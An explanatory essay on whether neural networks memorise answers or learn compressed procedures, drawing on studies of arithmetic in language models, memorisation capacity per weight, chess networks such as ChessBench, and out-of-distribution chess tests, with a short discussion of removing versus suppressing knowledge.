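# Whether neural networks store knowledge as lookup entries or as compressed structure, and what this means for removing beliefs

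## What is the difference between storing answers and storing a way to produce them?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another using many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the output to the next layer. The input can represent anything people can encode as numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, the pieces on a chessboard or the words of a sentence. The weights, or parameters, determine what the network computes. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them.

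A network's weights start random, and a training program adjusts them. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many millions of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word. The developers therefore do not choose the methods a model ends up with, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that developers mostly do not understand those methods.

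A network generalises when it gives good outputs for inputs that were not in its training data, and memorises when it can only reproduce its training examples. Both kinds of network give the same outputs on those examples, so a correct answer there doesn't show how the network stores it. Anyone who wants to remove something from a trained network, such as a private address or a recipe for a poison, needs to know whether the network memorised it or produces it by generalising.

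### Two ways to hold the same sums

There are 900 three-digit numbers, from 100 to 999, and so 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs of them to add. One way to hold all the answers is to write out a table with a row for every pair. The row for 347 + 286 contains 633. Each row is a *lookup entry*: a stored answer to one particular input, which says nothing about any other input. (Chess programs use literal tables of this sort for the opening moves and for positions with few pieces left.)

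The other way is the method children learn at school. To add 347 and 286, they first add the units, 7 + 6 = 13, then write 3 and carry 1. Next they add the tens and the carried 1, 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, and again write 3 and carry 1. Finally they add the hundreds and the carried 1, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which gives 633. The method needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. It is an example of *compressed structure*, a shared procedure that is shorter than the list of answers it produces and also works on inputs never seen before. For example, the same method can add 4,712 and 1,905, a pair that has no row in the table.

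The difference is clearest when something is deleted. Erasing the row for 347 + 286 from a table of answers leaves the other 809,999 rows intact, including the one for 286 + 347, which holds the same number. The school method produces 633 only when someone runs it on those two numbers, so there is no stored answer to erase. One can delete only a part of the method, and each part is used in many sums. Without the digit fact that 6 and 7 make 13, the method fails on 51,284 of the 810,000 sums. Without the carrying step, it fails on 564,975, about 70%. To make it fail on 347 + 286 alone, one would have to add an instruction that makes an exception of this pair. Forcing 222 + 222 to come out as 555 would take the same kind of exception.

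The school method has a small table inside it, so finding stored entries in a system does not by itself show how the whole system works. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) built image classifiers entirely from lookup tables. A single large table failed on new images. Arranging many small tables in layers, with each table taking only a few inputs and passing its result to the next layer, allowed the system to generalise. It classified new images well above chance and came fairly close to standard learning methods on some tasks.

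### Cases in between

Much of what networks do fits neither case. A *heuristic* is a partial rule that gives good answers on some range of inputs and fails outside it, and a network can handle many inputs by combining overlapping heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four open language models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. In the model they studied most closely, Meta's Llama3-8B, about 3,200 units did most of the computation for each arithmetical operation, and 91% of those responded to a pattern that a person could name. One unit became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180. Others responded to an even first number, or to a number in a certain range. Each unit made the answers that fitted its pattern slightly more likely, and their combined effect produced the answer 158.

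When a model combines several heuristics to produce an answer, the answer isn't stored in one place and doesn't depend on any single part, which changes what deletion does. When the researchers silenced all the units of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems that type covered fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Most answers survived because other heuristics still supported them. Silencing the several heuristics involved in a particular problem reduced accuracy on it far more, but those heuristics also help produce answers to other problems.

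Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. That distinction may be too sharp, because crude rules can combine into a sound method, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, a philosophical survey of such findings. They give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adding 36 and 59. One pathway computes that the sum is near 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and 95 satisfies both.

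*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a close relative of Llama3-8B, found machinery that looks much more like a procedure. It identified 28 units in Llama-3.1-8B that do the adding both for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. To check this, the researchers copied internal activity from the plain sum 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, and the model answered February. The 28 units fall into clusters that are each only a partial rule and perform the addition together. Each cluster tracks the sum only up to some repeating period, such as 2, 5 or 10, so a cluster with period 5 does not distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19.

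Models' mistakes in arithmetic also suggest that they follow a procedure rather than look up answers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested three leading models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on increasingly long additions, and all three did poorly as the numbers grew. Between 63% and 92% of their mistakes came from shifting one number sideways by a column or from mishandling a borderline carry, where the digits sum to 9 or 10. The carrying mistakes were largely consistent with each borderline carry going wrong independently with probability *p*, so that a sum with *n* of them comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A procedure with one unreliable step would produce this pattern, but a table with missing rows would not. Still, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports no consensus on how far models depend on abstract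 reasoning and how far on memorisation and heuristics, and speculates that they use a mixture. All of this evidence also concerns arithmetic, a skill for which there is a short, correct procedure for a network to find.

Language mixes the two differently, combining a rule with a list of exceptions. Most English verbs form the past tense with *-ed* (*help*, *helped*), but some do not (*sing*, *sang*). The rule also covers new verbs, such as *google*, the example in *Falling Through the Gaps* (2021). In a classic 1958 experiment, children and adults readily formed the past tense of invented verbs such as *rick*. The exceptions have to be learned more or less one by one. *How do we get there?* (2022) reports that a network Kirov and Cotterell trained to form past tenses in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) was nearly perfect on regular verbs it had not seen, but right on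 only 28.6% of unseen irregular ones. It presumably got some of those right because they belong to small families such as *sing*, *ring* and *drink*.

Deleting the exception *sang* leaves the general rule of adding *-ed*, which then produces *singed*. Something similar happens when children who used to say *came* learn the rule and for a time say *comed*. *Helped* is harder to delete than *sang* because the rule keeps producing it.

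### Description length

Description length measures this difference. The description length of some data is the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the shortest message from which a computer could rebuild the data exactly. The sums of two three-digit numbers run from 200 to 1,998, so there are 1,799 possible answers, and specifying one takes about 10.8 bits. A full table, listing the answers for all 810,000 pairs in order, therefore takes about 8.8 million bits, while a program for the school method of addition takes a few thousand bits. The length of the shortest possible program that produces the data is called its Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can compute it, so in practice researchers use the best compression they can find.

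If the 810,000 answers were random numbers, no such saving would be possible. There are 2ⁿ different strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, and each program produces only one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can shrink by more than ten bits. Nothing about a person's name determines their telephone number or date of birth, so arbitrary facts like these are close to random in this sense, and each has to be stored in full.

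Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turned the idea into a measurement. A model that assigns probability *p* to a string can serve as a code in which that string costs −log₂ *p* bits; the better the prediction, the shorter the code. They then compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for the general pattern in the data:

memorised information = *H*(string | reference) − *H*(string | reference and trained model)

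Here *H* is the description length with the named models available as aids. The subtraction is needed because a correct output alone is little evidence that a model stored the answer. A model that completes "2 to the power of 100" with the right 31 digits may have stored them or calculated them by multiplying.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can store by training small language models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. The amount stored rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a random table of 810,000 answers would fill about 2.4 million weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per weight in its own models on a different random task, so the rate should not be taken as universal. In both studies, though, capacity grew roughly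 in proportion to the number of weights.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, however, a model whose data exceeded its capacity memorised less about individual passages and predicted new text better. One explanation they offer is that a network without room for separate entries has to share information between them. Large models are trained on far more data than they can hold. The team cites one with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about a two-thousandth of that text.

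### The regeneration test

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the same contrast in two essays of November 2007. *Artificial Addition* is a parable about a world where nobody knows how addition works and engineers build calculators by typing in sums one at a time. The calculators cover numbers up to one hundred and display "Error: Outrange" when asked for two hundred plus two hundred. The experts debate how many more facts they need to enter before real addition appears.

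Yudkowsky drew a test for one's own knowledge from this in *Truly Part Of You* (2007): "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" If a calculator loses its row for seven plus six, a person has to type it in again, whereas someone who can count can quickly work out the answer. The test gets harder as more is deleted. Yudkowsky expected to be able to re-prove Pythagoras's theorem if he forgot every proof of it, but was less sure he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he forgot the statement too.

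One reader of the essay, who memorized as little as possible and derived the rest, remarked that knowledge compressed this way soon becomes unrecoverable if pieces go missing at random. That is true of the parts of a procedure, but not of the answers it produces. A person can work out a forgotten sum again from the carrying rule, but can recover the rule itself only if they still know something to rebuild it from, such as how to count. Another reader pointed out that some knowledge, such as the Spanish word for "desk", has to be memorized because understanding can't produce it.

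Yudkowsky saw the regrowth of deleted knowledge as a sign of real understanding, but it is the obstacle for anyone trying to remove that knowledge. An arbitrary fact stored as an entry should stay deleted if no copy survives elsewhere. An answer that follows from a rule, or from other facts in the model, will come back unless its source is also removed, and the model uses that source for other things. Models can also store one answer both ways. Queloz and Beckmann note that when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one pathway runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Cutting the direct pathway would leave the one through Texas in place.

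### Removal, suppression and belief

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it. *Removal* takes the information out of the weights, while *suppression* leaves it there but stops the model from expressing it. Further training can suppress an answer by changing the weights to block it, so showing that the weights changed does not prove removal. Strict removal hardly makes sense for a single answer that the model produces with a general procedure. If a model computes 347 + 286 by a general method of addition, there is no stored record of the sum to take out, so one can only block the answer or damage the method.

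A model's failure to answer correctly is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. Feucht and colleagues studied questions about months that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. When they copied the model's internal activity from these questions into a plain addition problem, it gave the correct sum, 30 in this example, in 63% of trials. The model had done the addition but failed to turn the result into a month. Queloz and Beckmann describe a more extreme case. Language models failed almost completely at balancing parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

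*Belief* here means an answer that a model gives consistently and uses in further inference, whether or not the model has experiences. The requirement of use excludes statements that affect nothing else, which Yudkowsky, borrowing from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, compared to a wheel that turns while nothing else moves with it. Anthropic's experiment on the Dallas question shows such use inside a model. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A model can also give an answer consistently but fail to use it. In a case that Queloz and Beckmann recount, OpenAI's GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, but then completed such a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words do not rhyme.

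## Could a strong chess network be a table of stored positions?

Chess programs already use literal tables for two parts of the game, so we can see how much space stored answers take and which positions they don't cover. The knowledge here is the skill of choosing good moves, for which nobody knows a short procedure like the school method of addition. A strong network must hold this skill in its weights, possibly as a very large table.

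### Opening books and endgame tablebases

An *opening book* is a stored list of chess positions from the start of the game, with the moves to play in each. While the game stays in the book, the program only looks up its moves. Once the opponent plays a move the book lacks, the program has to *search*, exploring possible future moves and scoring the positions they lead to.

An *endgame tablebase* is a table that stores the correct result for every position with few pieces left. A program builds it backwards. It lists all the positions with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates. It then marks the positions from which a player can force a marked position, and repeats this step until it can add no more. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

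The largest complete tablebase covers every position with up to seven pieces, including the two kings. There are 423,836,835,667,331 positions with exactly seven pieces, and the files take up 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Generating the files took five months. There are about ninety times as many positions with eight pieces. A partial table described in Lichess' *Op1* holds 1.3% of them in 63 tebibytes, and Lichess does not expect full eight-piece tables soon.

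In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10⁴³ possible positions. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) gives the formula, 64!/(32!(8!)²(2!)⁶), which counts the ways to place all 32 starting pieces on 64 squares when pieces of the same kind are interchangeable. By that estimate, the seven-piece table covers about one position in 2 × 10²⁸.

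Later estimates differ but lead to the same conclusion. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) drew two million arrangements at random from a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ that contains every legal position. He and his collaborators found that about 5.5% of the sample could arise in a real game. The mathematician Daniel Gourion showed that fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ arrangements remain if one leaves out positions with promoted pieces, which are rare in practice, but a table of that size would still be too large for any computer to store.

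Even real endgame tables are not pure lists of entries. The seven-piece files use only about 0.35 bits per position, although recording a win, draw or loss would take about 1.6 bits if the three were equally likely and followed no pattern. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, compared formats for all tables of up to five pieces. A plain file with a slot for every input took 113,121 mebibytes, and the standard format, Syzygy, took 378. Much of the saving comes from dropping impossible positions and mirror images. But Syzygy also replaces some stored results with calculation, leaving out those that a program can recover by searching the available captures.

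### ChessBench

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a network can play chess with neither a table nor search. It introduces ChessBench, a dataset of 530 million different boards from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. For every legal move on every board, Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days.

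The team trained three transformers, the type of network used in language models, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million weights. Each network takes a description of the board and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges that divide winning chances from 0% to 100%. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move (about 30 on an average board) and plays the one with the best prediction. Nothing outside the network explores the opponent's replies.

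The team did give the networks two small aids in live games. The first is a check for draws by repetition, which a network cannot detect from the current board alone. The second applies when a network gives each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning. Stockfish then confirms that the moves win and picks one, because the networks tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game.

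The first test used 1,000 games from a different month, and 14.7% of their boards also occurred in the training data, mostly from the first few moves. A second test used 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting boards had occurred in training. The network had to play the entire correct sequence of moves to solve a puzzle, and the largest network solved 95.4%.

Even if this network looked up all 133 familiar puzzles, it still solved about 95.3% of the other 9,867, whose starting boards were new to it. Lookup entries cannot explain those solutions, and the network has no stored answer to delete for a board it has never seen.

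In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. (Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%.) Against other programs it reached only 2299, well below the 2713 that Stockfish reached with the settings used to produce the training labels. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the network's two ratings: people resign lost games that programs play on, the two groups rarely meet so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical blunders more reliably. The rating against people is also based on only 174 games.

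The team also tested AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. Its network has 27.6 million weights and two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move, and the value output estimates who will win. AlphaZero normally combines both with search. The team ran it with 400 simulated lines of play per move, and then with each output alone. The ratings below come from a tournament among programs, so they cannot be compared with the Lichess ratings.

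| Program | Weights | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ChessBench network | 9 million | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Largest ChessBench network | 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 27.6 million | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 27.6 million | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 27.6 million | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
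| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | – | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search added 478 points to the strength of AlphaZero's better output. The strength of a program with search is a poor guide to what its network holds, so claims about storage should rest on the network alone. The table isn't a fair comparison of the training methods, because AlphaZero's network also received the earlier moves of the game and its developers designed it to work with search.

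### How much can a network store?

The overlap figures show that most of the answers could not have come from exact lookup. A separate check is whether a table of the training boards would fit in the weights.

That depends on how many bits each weight can hold. Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 by training models on random strings of 64 symbols, each drawn from a set of 2,048. Each symbol takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits and a dataset of *N* strings takes 704*N*. They measured how many fewer bits the dataset took to encode with the trained model, counted that saving as stored information, and took the largest saving across datasets of many sizes as the model's capacity.

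The capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight across models of different shapes when each weight took up 16 bits, and 3.83 when it took up 32. Doubling the space for each weight thus increased the capacity by only 9%. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

Networks store less when the task is closer to learning facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities and employers. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was useless filler, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20.

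*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts such estimates at 2 to 4 bits per weight, but some results are at or below the low end of that range. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for a small set of weights added to an already trained language model, and notes that the true capacity may be higher. The figure of about 0.8 bits in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* comes from the task most like chess, because the network had to learn a random label for each given input, just as a table of best moves lists one move for each given board.

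### Would the table fit?

The cheapest useful table for ChessBench would list only the best move for each board. Picking out one of 30 moves takes log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits, so at the most generous of the usual rates:

space needed = 530 million boards × 4.9 bits ≈ 2.6 billion bits

space available = 270 million weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 1 billion bits

The largest network could therefore hold about 37% of the table, even if it held nothing else. At 2 bits per weight it could hold 21%, and at 0.8 bits about 8%. The real share would probably be lower, because training went through the data only 2.67 times. Each board came up about 77 times, but with a different move nearly every time, so each label appeared fewer than three times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 repetitions to store 1 bit per weight. A table of all 15.3 billion labels, at 7 bits each, would need 107 billion bits.

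The mismatch is greater for smaller networks. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 9-million-weight network could store about 1.2% of the best-move table, yet it solved 88.9% of the puzzles. AlphaZero's network could store the best moves for about 20 million boards, which is less than half the number of games it played in training.

Real chess labels are heavily correlated, but the calculation above treats them as unrelated, like random strings. Many legal moves are plainly bad, and two boards that differ by one unimportant pawn often have the same best move. The largest network's billion bits, divided among 530 million boards, give about 1.8 bits per board, which is enough to pick one of three or four moves. If general rules narrowed the choice that far on every board, the network could in principle store which of the remaining moves was best for every board in its training data. The calculation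 therefore rules out a literal table but not a mixture of rules and stored exceptions, like the one that produces English past tenses. The smallest network has much less room for exceptions, at about 0.06 bits per board.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their network cannot be relying on memorisation, because most boards are new to it, and that it approximates Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their argument rules out memorisation of whole boards but not of fragments, since a remembered arrangement of pieces around a king could help on many boards that are new as a whole. Good predictions also do not show how the network computes them, or whether it does anything like looking ahead.

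The networks' behaviour during training fits the capacity estimates fairly well. When the team used only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million weights or more overfitted. They kept improving on the training boards while getting worse on new ones, which is a typical sign of memorising. Storing the best moves for those roughly 590,000 boards would take about 2.9 million bits, and 7 million weights can hold about 25 million. On the full dataset, none of the three networks overfitted.

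However, a network with room for a table won't necessarily build one. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, small networks learned to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock. Some had more than enough capacity to memorise all their training examples, but they answered new examples correctly from the start because they learned the general method faster than they could have memorised the answers. Larger networks memorised first and generalised later. A counting argument can therefore rule out a table in a network that is too small to hold one, but it can't prove that a large enough network is a table.

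### Can a network contain an opening book?

Chess programmers have raised a narrower objection about only the first moves of the game. Drost and Kappe (2020), in *Is this SF NN almost like 20 MB book?*, debated it with others on a forum soon after programmers began to combine Stockfish with a small neural network. The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto had pointed out that some tournaments ban opening books but allow networks, even though programmers can train a network to remember openings. Another participant, Milos, asked what would stop someone from encoding a book in a private format and calling it a network. A 20-megabyte file has room to list the best moves for more than 30 million boards.

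Henk Drost thought the objection did not apply to networks that only score positions, but did apply to those with a policy output, such as the one in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Dietrich Kappe replied with a network he had trained only on positions with 18 pieces or fewer. Every game starts with 32 pieces, so the network could not have seen an opening, but in a game against a similar network it played the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most respected openings.

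Milos answered that search explained this. Stockfish also finds the Ruy Lopez with a very crude scoring rule based on the pieces' number, mobility and placement, and no training on chess positions. The objection is sound, because Kappe's program searched at least 15 half-moves ahead on nearly every move of the opening. His game shows that a program can play a standard opening without having stored it, but it shows little about what the network contributed. ChessBench is better evidence on that point because it removes the search.

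A network can contain an opening book, but the book would soon end. If it stored one reply to each of the opponent's 30 or so possible moves at every turn, it would need 30ⁿ entries for the *n*th reply, which is about 24 million for the fifth and 729 million for the sixth. The largest ChessBench network has room for about 200 million entries, so the book would run out at the sixth move, with about 34 moves of a typical game left. Different move orders can lead to the same position, which would stretch the book a little. Human players and real books ignore most of the bad replies and follow popular lines much further, but an opponent can leave those lines at any time.

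The ChessBench test games contained about 63 different boards per game, and 14.7% of them had appeared in training. That suggests a game stayed within the training data for roughly its first nine boards, or four to five moves by each side. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because a board that occurred in many games was counted only once. Almost none of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

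Memorised openings probably don't explain the network's opening play either. The team had removed duplicate boards from the training data, so the starting position and common openings appeared only a handful of times. In a separate experiment with a 9-million-weight network and a tenth of the games, they put the duplicates back, so the network saw popular openings far more often. Its puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, and the share of test boards on which it chose the same move as Stockfish fell from 63.0% to 48.2%. The repetition would have helped a network memorise openings, but it left less training for the varied positions that follow them.

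## How do game-playing networks handle positions unlike any they were trained on?

Most of the ChessBench test boards were new to the networks, but they came from the same kind of games as the training boards and looked much like them. A network could have handled many of them by matching remembered fragments. That is much harder with *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. These inputs also help to separate knowledge of the rules, which are short, exact and the same on every board, from the skill of choosing a good move, which depends on the position.

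### Chess with a third queen

A pawn that reaches the far end of the board is promoted to another piece, usually a queen, so a player can have two or three queens. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed from the ChessBench data every board with a set of pieces that is possible only after a promotion, about 2.5 million out of 528 million. They then trained a 270-million-weight transformer on the rest. It reads a board and picks one of 1,968 moves, and no outside program stops it from picking an illegal one. An average board has about 30 legal moves, so a random pick would be legal less than 2% of the time.

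The team tested the network on ordinary boards and on several kinds that were missing from training. Some had promoted pieces, and others were starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The strangest boards had a lone black king against up to 15 white knights and four rooks, while White normally starts with two of each.

| Boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
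|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour of square | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network nearly always made a legal move on the boards in the last five lines, even though a table of the training boards would have no row for any of them. It must hold the rules of movement as compressed structure that works for each piece regardless of what else is on the board. That structure may well contain small tables, such as a list of the squares a knight can reach from each square, just as the school method of addition does.

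The network made four illegal moves on the 1,000 puzzles with promoted pieces, and all four involved a pin. A pinned piece shields its own king from attack, so it may not move out of the way. To spot a pin, a player has to trace a line across the board from the king to an enemy piece. A pinned piece appeared in 342 cases, so the network handled this rule correctly almost every time.

Move quality is harder to judge from the table. Agreement with Stockfish is a fair measure for puzzles, which normally have one right answer, and there it fell by less than three points when promoted pieces appeared. A player with three queens often has many winning moves, so the drop to about 30% on game positions may partly reflect different choices among good moves. Many first moves are also reasonable in Chess960, but the network seems to reuse a couple of standard opening moves with little regard for the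 pieces behind the pawns. It advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 starting positions, while Stockfish did so in 267. On the boards crowded with knights, where White has dozens of legal moves, 2% agreement is probably close to chance.

Complete games give a clearer comparison. Mészáros and colleagues had the network play tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% of the possible points in standard chess but only 36% in Chess960, even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in those games. The third variant, Horde, gives White 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time in Horde but won only 76 of 500 games.

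This split makes sense given how the network learned. A bishop moves the same way in every game, so nearly every training board helps teach the same rule, which also holds on strange boards. The value of a move, however, depends on how all the pieces are arranged. Training only rewards the network for judging this well in ordinary games, where heuristics are enough. Some heuristics carry over, such as capturing pieces, which is usually good in Horde too, but others stop working when the layout or the goal changes.

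The gap may be smaller in a better network. This one was rated only about 1550 in fast games on Lichess, compared with 2895 for the largest ChessBench network. Its Chess960 rating on Lichess was about the same, at 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in either variant.

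### Language models on random boards

General-purpose language models learn chess from text. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked several of these models for the best move in 1,500 positions, split into three groups of 500. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. The near positions were reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start, and did not occur in the database. For the random positions, a program placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

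The team measured the share of illegal moves and the average centipawn loss. Centipawn loss is how much a move worsens the player's position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn's value. The team capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum. Each cell below gives the share of illegal moves, then the average loss.

| Model and date of its answers | Familiar | Near | Random |
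|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (Sept–Oct 2025) | 3.0%; 56 | 21.0%; 441 | 65.0%; 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning (Sept–Oct 2025) | 0%; 9 | 0%; 70 | 12.4%; 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning (March 2026) | 0.2%; 14 | 8.2%; 207 | 51.6%; 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off (March 2026) | 2.2%; 35 | 17.0%; 434 | 72.0%; 830 |

The GPT-5 rows give moves as a start and target square, while the other rows use standard chess notation. In standard notation, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves on at least 70% of the random boards. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but every model did worse as positions became less familiar.

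Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that the models fail to generalise. The rules are the same on every board, so a system that had fully learned them might need longer on a strange board but should not break them more often. This argument is reasonable, but the rule about check matters much more on the random boards. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must deal with the attack at once, which makes most other moves illegal. The player to move was in check on 54% of the random boards and only 0.4% of the familiar ones. Depending on the model, positions in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on random boards.

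Even in positions without check, every model made more illegal moves on random boards than on near ones, so check does not fully explain the increase. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made illegal moves on 32.7% of the near boards without check and 51.7% of the random ones. But GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves on only 0.9% of random boards without check, compared with 21.9% of random boards with check. Given time to reason, it could apply the ordinary rules of movement to almost any arrangement of pieces, and its remaining mistakes came mostly from check.

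Claude's 72% failure rate is also partly an artefact of a length limit. The team limited its answers to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), and 40% of its answers on random boards reached that limit. The team counted these as failures because the instructions had asked for a single move and a short explanation. Without them, the failure rate was 54.3%.

The models may also have failed partly because they had trouble reading the board, rather than applying the rules. They received each board as a line of letters and numbers, and language models process text in chunks learned from common character sequences. The line for a well-known opening may form familiar chunks, while the line for a random board breaks into unusual ones. Pleiss and colleagues varied the notation for the answer, which did not change the overall pattern, but they did not vary the notation for the board.

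#### The Leela control

For comparison, the team ran Leela Chess Zero on the same boards, and it made no illegal moves. This isn't evidence of what its neural network learned, because the program ran as a full chess engine, in which ordinary code limits the search to legal moves.

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested RedPajama 3B, a small language model with no special chess training, on checkmate puzzles. The model gave a legal move 19.3% of the time. When a program rejected bad moves, explained why and allowed up to ten attempts, the figure rose to 95.3%. Ten attempts without feedback gave 50.8%, so the program's feedback accounted for much of the improvement.

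Leela's centipawn loss gives a rough idea of how much harder some positions are than others. It ranged from about 4 on its best group of positions to 54 on its worst, a fourteenfold difference, even though Leela was trained specifically for chess and could search. GPT-5's loss with minimal reasoning rose about fifteenfold from familiar to random boards, so much of that increase could come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. It is more telling that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better on random boards than a program picking legal moves at random, even when the team left out illegal moves.

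#### What more reasoning changes

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per random one. On random boards, the share of its moves that were illegal fell from 65% to 12.4%, and the average loss of its legal moves fell from 537 to 186 centipawns. But each extra thousand tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% on familiar boards and only 3.8% on random ones. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning in current models mainly amplifies memorisation.

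The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Reasoning should help less per token when a position takes longer to work out, whether or not the model is retrieving memories. A model that could only recall stored answers would gain little from thinking about a board with no close match in its training data. The large drop in illegal moves suggests that the model has usable knowledge of the rules but often fails to apply it when answering quickly.

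These results also cover only models released up to February 2026. Of the three newer models, the team tested only GPT-5 with more than minimal reasoning, so the figures do not show how the best models of late 2026 would do. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) continuously ranks newer models on chess and nine other games, but complete games mix familiar positions with unfamiliar ones. This matters because models can strongly prefer certain openings. In *Game Arena* (2026), all ten models tested, which were available in February 2026, favoured the Sicilian Defence, and the developers added a version with other openings to test how well the models adapted.

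Puzzle results don't settle the question either, because puzzles contain the usual patterns of human chess, which the random boards were designed to break. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 96% on one-move checkmates and 68% on puzzles that call for a defensive move.

### Why the specialist kept to the rules

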